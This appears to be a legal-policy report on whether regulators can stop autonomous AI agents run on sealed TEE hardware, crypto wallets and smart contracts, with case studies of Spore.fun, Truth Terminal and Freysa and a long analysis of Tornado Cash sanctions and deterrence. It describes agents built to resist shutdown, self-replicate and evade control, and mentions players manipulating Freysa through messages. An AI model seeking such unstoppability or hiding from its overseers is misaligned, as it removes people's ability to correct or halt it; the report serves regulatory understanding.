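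Spore.fun is the hardest case among the working systems that Hu and Rong describe. Its agents do not need the original maintainers of their model or harness, and they pay for their own computing. They all run on Phala Network, a compute market with sealed hardware. The owner of a Phala machine can cut its power even if the hardware hides the agent's data. That ends the agent unless another machine can restart it with the same memory and keys.

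## Testing who can alter sealed hardware, wallets and contracts

Who can stop, change or restart an agent like those on Phala depends on how its sealed hardware, wallet and any smart contracts divide control. All three can take power away from the person who launched the agent, but somebody else often still has it.

### What a trusted execution environment does

A TEE is designed to keep a program out of reach of the machine's owner, in four steps:

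1. Measurement: the processor loads the program into a sealed region of memory and calculates a hash, a short string that would come out differently if anyone had altered the program.
2. Isolation: while the program runs, the processor keeps the operating system and all other software out of the sealed region.
3. Remote attestation: the processor signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and confirm which program is running.
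4. Key release: if the hash is one they trust, they send the program a secret key, encrypted so that only this program can read it. The program can then unlock its saved memory or sign payments.

The procedure depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because a dishonest host who could read it could forge the reports. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this key as the "hardware root-of-trust", which software can neither read nor change. A TEE can also seal a program's saved data, so that someone who copies the disk cannot read it.

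Businesses use TEEs to protect confidential data from the cloud companies that process it. TEEs can now run AI models too. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia made this generally available on its H100 processors in June 2024, and that using a TEE slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7%. An agent can therefore keep both its model and its keys in sealed hardware with little loss of speed.

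### Reading, changing and switching off

Sealed hardware affects three powers differently. The table shows who has each of them if the hardware works as designed.

| | Read what runs inside | Change it | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's owner | No | No | Yes |
| The person who launched the agent | Only if the program allows it | Only if the program or the key-release rule allows it | Only if the program allows it |
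| Whoever sets the key-release rule | Yes, by approving a version that reveals its data | Yes, by approving a new version | At the next restart, by withholding the key |
| The chip maker | No | No | Perhaps at the next restart, by revoking the chip's certificate |

Sealed hardware is deliberately designed to let its owner shut down the programs running on it. In AMD's version, according to enclaive's *Threat Model*, the host's control software can terminate a customer's virtual machine at any time. Bertani et al.'s *Confidential Computing* compares four technologies, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, none of which protects a customer's program against a host that stops it from running. A cloud company would be unlikely to buy chips that prevented it from disconnecting customers who don't pay.

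Researchers have shown weaknesses in such hardware, so a "no" in the table is not a guarantee. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that users face some risks even if cloud companies follow its guidelines. Allen and colleagues write that a TEE mainly protects a program against other software, so users must also trust the host to guard the machine.

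The key-release rule can give control to someone who never touches the machine. If the rule accepts only one hash forever, nobody can update the agent, even to repair a security flaw. But if a company, a group of signers or a token vote can approve new hashes, it can approve a version with a spending limit or an off switch, and that version will receive the old one's memory and keys when a host starts it.

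Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that the manufacturer cannot remotely access the sealed region. That seems right about the design, but the manufacturer still decides which chips count as genuine. It issues their certificates and can publish a list of the ones it has revoked. Anyone who checks that list before releasing a key will refuse a machine with a revoked certificate. An agent that already has its keys can keep running, so revocation may have no effect until it restarts, and none at all if the key-release rule doesn't require checking the list. Revocation also affects every other customer who relies on that chip.

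To restart the agent elsewhere, someone needs its program, its saved memory and its keys. The program is often public and a backup of the memory is easy to keep, so restarting the agent usually depends on having the keys. If the only copy of the wallet key is in the sealed memory, cutting the power leaves no one able to move the agent's money. A regulator that wants the money for the agent's victims has to secure it first, which may mean leaving a harmful agent running.

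Sealed hardware would hardly change who could stop the invented exchange. Its three hosts could already switch the agent off but not rewrite it. However, they would lose any ability to show an investigator how the agent arrived at its false prices, which would make the fraud harder to prove.

### Who can spend the agent's money

Anyone who has a wallet's private key can control the wallet, and copying the key leaves no trace on the blockchain. A deployer who created the wallet and then gave the key to the agent may have kept a copy. If the agent's program generated the key inside a TEE and cannot reveal it, remote attestation gives outsiders good reason to believe no copy exists.

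*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design in which dedicated hardware holds a signing key and signs on request, so neither the agent nor its host ever sees the key. This protects the key from theft, but an attacker can still manipulate the agent into requesting harmful payments. To stop those payments, somebody has to withdraw the agent's access to the hardware.

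Companies such as Turnkey offer signing as a service. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that a sealed program signs only requests that meet set limits. Whoever sets the limits could stop the agent's spending by reducing its allowance to zero, without having the key. The survey recommends that such services include kill switches and ways to revoke keys, because an autonomous agent can do more damage before anyone notices.

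*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the wallet operator separately from the agent, the model provider and the person or institution the agent acts for. Regulators should make the same distinction, because the operator may be a company with an office even when the deployer is anonymous.

If a multisig wallet has m keys and a payment needs n signatures, any n holders can make a payment, and m − n + 1 must refuse to sign to block one. For the invented exchange's two-of-three wallet, both numbers are two. In a four-of-twelve wallet, four holders can make a payment, but nine must refuse to sign to block it. With a low threshold, a regulator therefore needs fewer holders to cooperate to return money to victims, but more to cut off the agent's funds.

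In threshold signing, each holder has part of a single key, and enough holders can sign together without assembling the whole key. Because the blockchain records one ordinary signature, an investigator cannot tell from the ledger whether twelve people share the wallet or one person owns it.

### Upgrade keys, time locks and token votes

Programmers often make a smart contract changeable by splitting it in two. The first contract has a permanent address, holds the money, and passes each customer's request to the second, which contains the rules. Whoever holds the upgrade key can replace the second contract. The replacement is visible on the blockchain, but customers may not notice it.

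In 2022, a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and later placed some of the proceeds in contracts managed through a company called Oasis. The English High Court ordered Oasis in 2023 to take the steps needed to retrieve the assets. Four of the twelve holders of Oasis's administrative keys were enough to change the contracts, and about $225 million left the thief's account without the thief's signature. Oasis said it had only just learned that its signers could do this. A regulator should therefore ask the people in charge what they can do and also have someone examine the code.

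A time lock delays a change after somebody has ordered it, often by about two days. Customers can see the change coming and withdraw their money if they object, but a wrongdoer gets the same warning. If the invented exchange's upgrade key had a time lock, its unknown holder would have to wait two days to correct the prices, and customers would lose another $20,000 in that time.

When a DAO controls upgrades, its members have to vote first. With a three-day vote and a two-day time lock, correcting the prices would take at least five days, during which customers would lose $50,000. The membership can also change during a dispute, because anyone can buy or borrow tokens. In April 2022 someone briefly borrowed enough voting power to control Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, and passed a proposal that handed over its reserves. The project lost about $182 million. A delay between the vote and the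 payment would have given other members a chance to respond.

These arrangements can depend on one another. For example, a multisig wallet may hold an upgrade key, and token holders may be able to vote to replace the wallet's signers. An analyst has to trace the permissions until they reach identifiable people, an unknown keyholder or a contract that nobody can change.

### Stablecoin issuers and other outside suppliers

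Even a contract with no upgrade key can depend on outsiders. For example, a stablecoin's issuer can often freeze coins that a contract holds. In August 2021 a hacker took about $610 million in various crypto-assets from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The issuer Tether froze about $33 million of its coin, USDT, but could not freeze the other assets.

A freeze is fast, and it is one of the more precise powers available because it affects only the chosen address. But it works only while the agent holds that coin. If the agent keeps its savings in a blockchain's own currency, such as ether, there is no issuer to freeze them.

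Contracts also cannot look up information outside the blockchain, so a contract that needs a share price or a sports result relies on an "oracle", a service that supplies the data. According to Allen and colleagues, a committee of computers often fetches the data and combines the answers. If enough members withheld their answers, a contract that needed the data could not act. The invented exchange's contract likewise depends on the agent's signed prices.

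### Whether a blockchain can discriminate

Validators maintain the ledger that records every wallet and contract, so they may be able to override any of the arrangements above. Hu and Rong deny this in *Sovereign Agents*. They argue that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the rules and face economic penalties, and that a blockchain as a whole "cannot discriminate based on the identity or intentions of transacting parties".

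Ethereum's response to a theft in 2016 is a counterexample. An investment fund called The DAO had raised roughly $150 million in ether and kept it in a smart contract. On 17 June a thief exploited an error in the contract and took about a third of the ether, but the fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing it for several weeks. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and most of the network adopted the software on 20 July. People who objected continued the old version of the ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, without the transfer.

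The change targeted one set of accounts because of what their owner had done, without reversing anyone else's payments. The DAO's contract had no upgrade key that would have allowed this. The people who run a blockchain can therefore alter a contract even when nobody holds a key to it.

The validators of Sui, a newer blockchain, acted much faster. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the network, and moved roughly $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators began to refuse transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze about $160 million. A week later, validators and the people who had deposited money with them voted on whether to recover the frozen assets. Votes representing about 90% of the deposited money were in favour, and a software update then allowed the assets to be moved without the thief's key.

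Validators can also halt a whole network. BNB Chain's validators did so for several hours in October 2022, after a thief obtained about $570 million of its currency. The halt contained most of the loss but interrupted service for every other user, so this method is too crude for dealing with one agent.

Hu and Rong's claim is more accurate for a validator acting alone. Ethereum randomly chooses a validator to propose a block every 12 seconds. If a share p of validators leave out an agent's payment and the rest include it, the payment waits an average of 1/(1 − p) blocks. Even if 90% refuse, that is only ten blocks, or two minutes. To keep the payment out permanently, a majority would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contained it. On Sui in 2025, a transaction needed approval from validators with more than two thirds of the deposited money, so those with a third could block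 it completely.

The claim about penalties is wrong for Ethereum. Ethereum punishes validators for offences such as signing two conflicting blocks, but a validator who leaves out a transaction loses only the fee. Some blocks omitted Tornado Cash transactions after the US sanctions. Later in *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong suggest that by acting together, validators might achieve what none could alone, which fits the evidence much better.

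People who have the power to intervene may not use it. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract on which hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Restoring the contract would have taken nothing from anyone else, but a majority in a poll of ether holders opposed it, and the contract was never restored. Ethereum also did not reverse the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. By then its ledger supported far more activity than in 2016, and the thieves were moving the money quickly. Ethereum's validators probably wouldn't act against an agent that quotes false prices for $10,000 a day, although a smaller network's validators might be more willing to.

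### Spore.fun, Truth Terminal and Freysa

Hu and Rong use three working systems to illustrate different degrees of independence. Each depends on several parties that could withdraw something it needs.

| | What it depends on | Who could withdraw it | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | Sealed computers, token sales and an audience | Phala, the token platform Pump.fun, X, and the developers through a kill switch | One agent still alive on 18 May 2025 |
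| Truth Terminal | A model and a server, an account on X, and a wallet | Its creator Andy Ayrey, X, and whoever holds the wallet's keys | Still active in October 2025 |
| Freysa's first game | A language model, the program that ran it, and a contract holding the prize | The developers and the model's provider | Ended in November 2024, when a player won |

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun as "near-maximally sovereign" and say that even the original developers cannot terminate its agents or access their private keys. Their earlier case study, *Spore in the Wild* (2025), contradicts the claim about termination. For that study, they interviewed two of the developers and collected 17,214 posts by the original agent. They report that the developers' own "kill switch" can terminate any agent at will. The developers may have removed the switch since then, but *Sovereign Agents*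 does not mention it.

The developers may also be able to stop the agents by cutting off their hosting. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team created Spore.fun, and Phala says on its website that its "TEE servers" host the agents. If Phala owns those servers, it can cut the power to any agent without using a kill switch. If other people own them, Phala would need the owners' help, or would have to stop its network from giving the agents new machines. *Spore in the Wild* refers to a "distributed TEE cluster", which could describe either arrangement.

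The claim about keys may still be true, because someone could be able to shut down an agent without being able to spend its money. On 18 May 2025 the original agent's wallet held about $114,000. An agent that fails under Spore.fun's rules transfers its remaining money to a common treasury as it shuts down. If someone cut the power, that transfer might never happen.

Spore.fun also depends on two outside platforms, Pump.fun and X. Each new agent issues a token through Pump.fun, and the token must reach a valuation of $500,000 before the agent can reproduce. If Pump.fun refused to list the tokens, it would block the usual way of starting new agents but would not stop existing ones. X limits how often accounts can post, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent whose account was suspended would lose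 the audience that buys its token, but could keep paying for computers until its money ran out.

In practice, the agents ended mainly because of the market. The original had 13 descendants over four generations, and none was left by 18 May 2025. Other traders' bots bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers. The developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect later generations, which shows that they could change the rules for new agents, whether or not they could alter one already running.

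Truth Terminal depends more on its creator, Ayrey, than on any blockchain. Ayrey has said that he reviewed its posts before they appeared, and he later set up a non-profit to look after its wallets and other assets. An ordinary court order to Ayrey and the non-profit could probably have stopped the posting and the spending.

In Freysa's first game, players paid for each message they sent. The agent refused the first 481, and the sender of the 482nd won about $47,000. A program outside the blockchain had to pass each message to a language model. If the developers had switched off that program, Freysa would have made no more decisions, although they would still not have received the prize. This qualifies Hu and Rong's point that only persuasion could override Freysa's decisions.

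A TEE protects a program from tampering, but people can still influence the program through the messages it reads. Players persuaded Freysa to change its behaviour once in 482 attempts, which is not reliable enough to count as causal control. People influenced Spore.fun's original agent in a similar way, repeating an insult so often that it filled the agent's memory and the agent began using it.

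### Execution autonomy and infrastructural hardness

Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomous" that people often confuse. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of strictly following programmed rules. A system has execution autonomy if it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's AI agents have considerable intelligence autonomy, but their operators can usually turn off the servers. An unalterable smart contract has execution autonomy but no intelligence.

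A wallet gives an agent neither kind of autonomy. It lets the agent pay for things without a person approving each payment. Allen and colleagues call this automation, and ordinary banking software can do it too.

The two kinds of autonomy are technically hard to combine. Every validator on a typical smart-contract blockchain repeats every calculation, so running a large language model there would be far too expensive. The model has to run on a machine elsewhere, and that machine has an owner. An agent's money and contracts can therefore have execution autonomy that the agent itself lacks.

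Hu and Rong's term for this resistance is "infrastructural hardness", the degree to which the underlying systems withstand collapse or intervention by a single party. They list six contributing properties:

- how many machines run the system and how widely they are spread;
- whether the agent alone controls its keys and assets;
- whether changing the rules requires a collective decision;
- whether the agent has enough resources to survive the loss of a provider;
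- whether anyone can modify the code;
- how far past choices limit later changes.

The list gives an analyst useful questions but no way to combine the answers. Hu and Rong say that the properties of different layers combine into an overall hardness, but also that an agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer. When the aim is to stop an agent, that vulnerability matters more than the overall hardness. Spore.fun would do well on most of the list, but if the developers still have their kill switch, they alone can end any agent regardless of its other protections.

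Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, classify agents in a way that shows more directly who can stop them. They define four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out tasks using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | The host shuts it down, however much money it has |
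| 3 | Also start copies of itself elsewhere | Others shut down copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also revise its own methods and code as conditions change | No single party |

To reach level 2, the agent's expected income must at least cover its costs for the model, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 depends on how fast copies appear compared with how fast others remove them. This comparison works if the copies fail independently, but if they share a dependency, such as a single account with a closed model's provider, losing it can end them all at once.

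The copies may also share a wallet, and Qu and colleagues note that a developer could then stop them from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the money. They expect income-sharing arrangements with developers to appear early, because developers want to profit from their agents. Some developers may therefore keep a means of control that a regulator can order them to use.

Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but call such agents a "near-term possibility". They regard Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial examples and note that most such systems have a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty tokens. Other ways of earning money looked difficult when they wrote. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, leading agents had very low success rates, such as 2.5%. Models have improved a lot since then, so that figure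 is a poor guide to what agents could earn now.

Some agents may be able to cover these costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from automatically written blog posts, and a model whose maker reports running costs of roughly $1 an hour. An agent with that income and that model would spend $168 a week running it and have about $32 left for hosting and everything else. At the same rate, the $114,000 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet would run the model for 13 years without any further income.

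Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because the necessary parts already exist. This is a good argument that someone could eventually build one, but weaker evidence that one will appear soon. The parts would have to work together for months without human help, and Qu and colleagues say that long-term reliability and safe self-modification are still unsolved.

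## Deterrence when the people punished cannot stop the system

The threat of punishment can affect whether someone builds an agent that nobody can stop, even if punishing the builder would do nothing to the agent. The decision to build it depends partly on what the builder expects to happen afterwards.

### How deterrence works

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled the decision to commit a crime as a comparison between the gain and the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A person refrains if the expected punishment is greater than the gain. Suppose a deployer would gain 100 from launching an illegal agent, and the punishment is as bad as losing 1,000. If the deployer thinks the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected punishment is 500 and the deployer refrains, but at 2% it is 20 and the deployer launches. With these figures, the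 threat works only if the deployer thinks the chance is above 10%.

Anonymous deployers are hard to deter because they are hard to catch. If a deployer has a 2% chance of getting caught, the punishment would have to be more than 50 times as large as the gain to deter them. Courts soon run out of heavier punishments, since they can't take more money than a person has. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have also found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

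Deterrence influences decisions that people have yet to make, such as whether to deploy, use, fund or host an agent, so it does not depend on anyone's control over a running system. Punishing someone who has already released an unalterable program can influence only what they and others do next.

Tornado Cash is probably the best available test of these ideas, although it is not an AI system. Its developers were known, nobody could alter its core code, and a public ledger recorded how much people used it before and after the authorities acted.

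### The sanctions and the prosecutions

A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, in a smart contract that pools it with other people's deposits of the same size. The user later withdraws the money to a new address by providing a cryptographic proof that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which one. If the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who is withdrawing. Each user's privacy therefore depends on how many other people use the pool.

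The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) placed Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. According to Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity*, OFAC also listed 45 associated addresses. Americans and anyone in the United States could no longer legally deal with them.

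In *Van Loon*, six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and a federal court sided with the Treasury on 17 August 2023. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the judge reasoned that the founders, the developers and a DAO formed an association, a body of people with a common purpose, and that OFAC could sanction an association. The appeal court overturned that decision in November 2024, and the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

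Meanwhile, prosecutors in two countries pursued the people who wrote the code. Dutch police arrested one of the three founders, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, and a court sentenced him in May 2024 to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court found that thieves had laundered at least $1.2 billion of ether from 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion on a broader count. Almost $450 million came from one theft from the online game Axie Infinity.

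Pertsev argued that the technical design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court replied that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that ability in. It also noted that he knew from group chats about the thefts and kept developing the tool until his arrest.

Pertsev appealed within days, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). He left detention in early 2025 to work on his case. His appeal still had no hearing date when his lawyer spoke at a 2026 conference. The moderator hoped it would be heard in 2027, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*.

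US authorities arrested another founder, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to evade sanctions. They charged the third founder, Roman Semenov, at the same time, but he was still at large when Storm stood trial. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the jury deliberated for five days in the summer of 2025. It convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two.

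Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial of Storm on those two charges, and Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn his conviction. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that she heard arguments on 9 April 2026 but did not rule immediately, so both the conviction and the retrial remained unresolved. The same article describes a contradiction in US policy. After the verdict, a senior Justice Department official had said the department would not authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that merely automates transactions between users, yet prosecutors in New York continued with Storm's case.

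### How far use fell

Two studies measured what happened to Tornado Cash after the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers the four ether pools on Ethereum. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) adds two other blockchains on which Tornado Cash ran, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon.

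| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to December 2023 | January 2020 to June 2025 |
| Fall in transactions | 72%, comparing weekly averages before and after | More than 90% within a month, on all three blockchains |
| New depositing addresses on Ethereum | From 297 a week to 70 | From over 600 a week, down by more than 90% |
| Money held in the Ethereum pools | Recovered in all but the largest pool | Fell by over two thirds in 18 months |
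| After the delisting in March 2025 | Not covered | No rebound |

The two figures for transactions differ partly because the first month was probably worse than the average of the following 17. Cristodaro and colleagues may also have started from too high a figure. They report that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which would mean over 500,000 between January 2020 and the sanctions. But their totals show only about 202,000 up to June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues' average of 1,184 a week fits those totals much better, so their 72% is the safer estimate of the lasting fall on Ethereum.

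The disagreement over money matters more, because privacy depends on how many deposits stay in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a run in which users withdrew, those who remained had less privacy, and more of them left. However, subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their totals leaves about 148,000 ether in the Ethereum pools in June 2025. They put the earlier peak at a little over 200,000 ether, so a fall of two thirds followed by further outflows would have left less than half of the 148,000. Their data fit better with the recovery that Brownworth and colleagues found. People used Tornado Cash much less often after the sanctions, but it could still hide a transaction among hundreds or thousands of others.

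The sanctions very likely caused most of the initial fall. Use dropped in the same week on three blockchains, and the price of Tornado Cash's own token reached a local peak the day before the announcement, then fell by about 60% within days. A general decline in crypto trading would probably not have been so sudden. But Pertsev was arrested the same month, which may have contributed to the fall. Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar unsanctioned service for comparison, which they acknowledge would have been useful.

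Some of the activity may have moved elsewhere. The count covered only the official contracts, not copies of them, and could not include private transfers between blockchains. Measured use would have fallen by the same amount even if half of the missing users had switched to a copy.

The number of transactions is also a poor measure of the amount of money moved, since one deposit of 100 ether moves as much as 1,000 deposits of 0.1. It is an even worse measure of crime. Blockworks cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that 10.5% of the money sent through Tornado Cash was stolen. If so, the total could have fallen by 89.5% while the amount of stolen money stayed the same.

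That is an extreme case, but thieves were probably harder to deter than other users. Suppose everyone faced an expected punishment of 500. Someone who valued privacy at 100 would stop, while a thief with 10,000 to hide would carry on. The Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers behind the Axie Infinity theft, had little reason to fear an American court.

The evidence on the delisting is also limited. Cristodaro and colleagues write in their summary that activity partially recovered, but their results show no rebound on any of the three blockchains. Their data end on 19 June 2025, 13 weeks after the delisting and before Storm's trial. Users may have needed longer to return, or may have been waiting to see whether the jury would convict him.

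### How intermediaries responded

Several parties handle an Ethereum transaction before it reaches the ledger:

1. The user sends it, usually through a website or a wallet app.
2. A builder collects transactions and arranges them into a block.
3. A relay passes the builder's offer to the proposer, the validator whose turn it is to add a block.
4. The proposer chooses a block, normally the one that pays the most.
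5. The other computers on the network, of which there were about 7,500, check the block and record it.

Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among users and weakened at each later stage. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallets removed access or displayed warnings, and that some companies that connect users to the blockchain refused to pass on Tornado Cash transactions.

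Most large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for another year. Then, in late August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped. After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders handled went through one company, Titan Builder, which had built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February.

Brownworth and colleagues credit the court ruling of 17 August, which seemed to settle that OFAC had the authority to sanction the software. This is plausible, but US authorities arrested Storm in the same month. A builder might have stopped because the law was clearer or because someone connected with Tornado Cash now faced prison, and the data don't show which.

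The builders' change of policy had a surprisingly small effect. Before the ruling, about 1.4% of blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction, and afterwards the share fell by roughly 0.2 percentage points. Among builders other than Titan and the smaller Faith Builder, the fall was more than four times as large. Even a user who had to wait for a block from Titan would have waited just under two minutes on average.

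A single builder willing to include its transactions, Titan, was enough to keep Tornado Cash working. If Titan had also stopped including them and no other builder had replaced it, users would have had trouble using Tornado Cash. Brownworth and colleagues reasonably call the network's resistance to censorship fragile.

Proposers can't see what is in a block before choosing it, but they know who built it, so they can avoid builders who include Tornado Cash transactions. Some unidentified proposers never accepted a block that contained one. The two largest proposers, which together had 40% of blocks, accepted such blocks throughout. No operator of the thousands of computers that check blocks tried to reject one for including these transactions.

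Money doesn't explain the lack of cooperation, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid up to 23% less in priority fees than other blocks. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the motives were philosophical. Some probably were, but a proposer who simply left the standard software running would have behaved the same way. OFAC's guidance was also vague, so others may have believed they were complying with the law.

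### Fear or loss of access

Use of Tornado Cash could have fallen because people were afraid or because they could no longer reach it easily. Builders can't account for much of the fall, since most began filtering a year later. But the websites, wallets and exchanges responded early, and a person who relied on the website might have stopped without hearing of OFAC.

Some of the evidence suggests that fear reduced activity more than the loss of the website did. The contracts still worked, and the developers had published the website's code in 2020, so anyone with enough skill could run their own copy. Cristodaro and colleagues found that activity fell fastest in the largest pools and more gradually in the smaller ones. If losing the website had been the main problem, one would expect activity to fall faster in the smaller pools, since people moving 100 ether at a time are more likely to have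 the skill or the help to manage without it.

However, they may also have left because some exchanges were blocking the listed addresses, and someone with a large sum usually needs an exchange to turn it into ordinary money. Use also fell nearly as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which had weaker ties to the United States. Fear may have spread there, but many people used the same wallet app on all three blockchains, so lost access could also explain the fall. Neither group of researchers could compare users who had lost access with users who had only heard the threat, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from lost access and how much from fear.

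Deterrence and control worked together against Tornado Cash. OFAC threatened intermediaries it could find, and some of them used what control they had. A wallet company that removed Tornado Cash from its app, for example, did so because it feared penalties or a bad reputation. This approach could also work against an AI agent if the agent depends on companies that are both easy to find and hard to replace.

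### The four aims of punishment

Hu and Rong use Tornado Cash to argue that the four traditional aims of criminal justice "fail simultaneously" for decentralised AI. They argue that retribution fails because there is no one to blame, and deterrence fails because neither the threat of imprisonment nor imprisonment itself affected how Tornado Cash operated. Incapacitation fails because imprisoning the developer does not stop the system, and rehabilitation fails because nobody can reform unalterable code.

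These arguments switch between the people and the program. Courts punish people, and the results look different if one asks about each separately:

| Aim | For Tornado Cash's developers | For its smart contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution: giving wrongdoers what they deserve | Possible, if they did wrong | Makes no sense |
| Deterrence: discouraging offences | Can affect what they and others do next | Code does not respond to threats |
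| Incapacitation: making an offender unable to offend again | Detention ended Pertsev's work on the tool | The contracts kept running |
| Rehabilitation: reforming the offender | Possible | Nobody can change the contracts |

The claim is right about the contracts but not about the developers. The four aims also could not all fail in the Tornado Cash case for the reasons Hu and Rong give, because their argument about retribution depends on an accountability gap, and the authorities knew who the founders were. All four could fail together only if the people responsible were unknown and no one could control the system.

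Although the Tornado Cash contracts survived, detaining Pertsev stopped his work on the system. According to Rechtspraak, he had kept improving it until his arrest, and each step made its users harder to trace. Such incapacitation could matter even more for an AI agent, which may fall behind as other people's defences improve if its developer can no longer update it.

The case for deterring users and intermediaries is strong. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the sanctions sharply reduced the number of transactions because intermediaries complied, but they judge success by whether the code kept running. If the aim is to reduce money laundering, the amount of use is the better measure, although the fall in total use doesn't show how much laundering stopped.

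It is much less clear whether the prosecutions deterred other developers. Pertsev's sentence can't have caused the collapse in use, which came almost two years earlier, and neither group of researchers counted how many people gave up plans for similar software. The best hints come from opponents of the prosecutions. At the conference where Pertsev's lawyer spoke, André Omietanski, the chief lawyer of the software company Aztec Labs, warned that developers would avoid setting up in the Netherlands or the EU. He has an interest in saying so. If he is right, the threat of prosecution influences developers, but it may lead them to move abroad and write the same code there.

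### Agents with and without users

Tornado Cash was unusually vulnerable to losing its users, because each person who left reduced the privacy of those who stayed. Some AI agents also depend on people choosing to take part. Truth Terminal needed an audience, and Spore.fun's agents needed buyers for their tokens. The invented exchange needs customers, so a regulator could try to reduce the harm by publishing a warning and threatening to punish anyone who promotes the exchange.

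Suppose the exchange's agent earns $500 a day in fees and spends $100 a day on hosting and other costs. If it lost 72% of its business, it would still earn $140 a day and could continue indefinitely. If it lost 90%, it would earn $50 a day, and savings of $18,000 would cover the shortfall for 360 days. Even a fall as steep as the one at Tornado Cash might not stop the agent soon enough to matter.

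Customers' losses could fall faster than that, from $10,000 a day to $2,800 or $1,000, if everyone were equally likely to leave. But the agent cheats only inexperienced customers, who are probably the least likely to see a warning, so the experienced traders might leave while most of the victims stayed.

Other agents don't need willing users. An agent that breaks into computers or sends fraudulent emails targets people who never chose to deal with it, so a regulator cannot protect them by threatening its users. The regulator can still threaten people who might deploy, fund or host the agent, or buy what it steals.

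If a regulator deters nine out of ten hosts, the agent loses nothing as long as the tenth has a spare machine, whereas deterring nine out of ten customers leaves the agent with only a tenth of its customers. Titan Builder was an example of this on Ethereum.

The remaining host is also likely to have the least to fear from punishment. Suppose two hosts would each gain 100 from renting the agent a machine and lose 1,000 if punished. The host in a country that catches half of its offenders expects to lose 500, so it refuses. The host in a country that catches 2% expects to lose only 20, so it accepts. Threats to hosts therefore work best against agents that need equipment only a few companies have, since those companies may all be in countries with stronger enforcement.

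The best time to deter someone from deploying an agent without users is before launch. They can still decide not to launch it, and they may have left traces, such as payments for equipment, that raise the chance of getting caught. After launch, threatening the deployer is useful only if the deployer can still affect the agent. If the deployer has kept a copy of the keys, offering a lighter sentence for handing them over may achieve more than threatening a heavier one.

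### Punishing people who cannot comply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that punishing someone is fair only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. A developer who cannot alter a running system seems to have neither. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, made this argument at the 2026 conference. The DeFi Education Fund reports that she asked whether someone who cannot change the code should be responsible forever for what other people do with it, and noted that the police don't raid a car manufacturer when criminals escape in one of its cars.

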